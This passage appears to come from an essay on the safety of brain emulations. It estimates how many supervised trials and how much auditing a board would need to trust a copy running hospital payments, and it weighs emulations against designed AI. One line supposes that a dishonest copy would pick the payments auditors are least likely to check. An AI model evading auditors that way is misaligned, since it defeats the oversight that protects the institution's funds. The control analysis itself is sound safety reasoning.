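For one supervised copy at human speed, the board can accept far fewer than 300,000 trials. If auditors stop 99 per cent of improper payments before the money leaves, a copy that attempts one at one in every 1,000 opportunities will succeed at one in 100,000, and 3,000 clean trials are enough to support the one-in-1,000 figure. The 99 per cent is probably optimistic, because a dishonest copy would pick the payments that auditors were least likely to check. But the board can pause the copy, and can lose at most a hospital's budget. In that setting, the board can rely mostly on the forbidden list, a modest test of choices and good auditors, and it matters little whether the copy would agree with Mara after a year's reflection.

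Differences of taste that are harmless in one person can do harm when that person is copied many times. If one administrator thinks small clinics are a waste of money, her colleagues will argue with her. If her copies run every hospital in the country, there may be no small clinics left, even though no copy has done anything forbidden. The people in charge would have to look at the combined effect of the copies as well as at each copy, and would have good reason to copy several people who disagree with one another.

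Large numbers of copies also bring political power, which none of the standards limits. Dearnaley proposes in *3. Uploading* that all copies of a person, and the original if she is still alive, should share one vote, so that nobody can win an election by duplicating herself. Theft is another risk, and Eckersley and Sandberg argue that developing emulation openly would make it safer if computers can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. Neither vote sharing nor computer security depends on whether the copies have kept anyone's values.

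The claim that an emulation would be safer than a mind designed from scratch requires the least likeness to the original person. *Digital people could make AI safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that we could trust emulations "as much as we trust any humans". A copy of Mara wouldn't need to keep her particular values for that. It could be wrong about her priorities, her friends and her opinion of small clinics, and still have the ordinary human reluctance to hurt people. A commenter doubted that this would be true of the earliest emulations. The post's author accepted that they might be less predictable, but thought they would still be far closer to human values than AI systems are by default.

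The comparative claim also needs a less demanding bound. If a designed mind had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, an emulation with a 5 per cent chance would be safer, and by the rule of three, 60 independent trials without a disaster could support that figure. But nobody can run 60 trials of giving an emulation control of the world, so the evidence would have to come from smaller tests and from what we know about people, which is better than what we know about minds nobody has built yet. The claim would be weaker if the builders couldn't measure how Mara's neurons learn and instead trained the model until it performed well, because they might end up with a capable mind that resembled a human mostly on the surface.

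Salamon thinks that having emulations first would probably improve our chances, partly because a cautious group with a four-year lead could do four thousand years of work by running emulations at a thousand times human speed. But she notes that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation, and she leaves open which would gain more.
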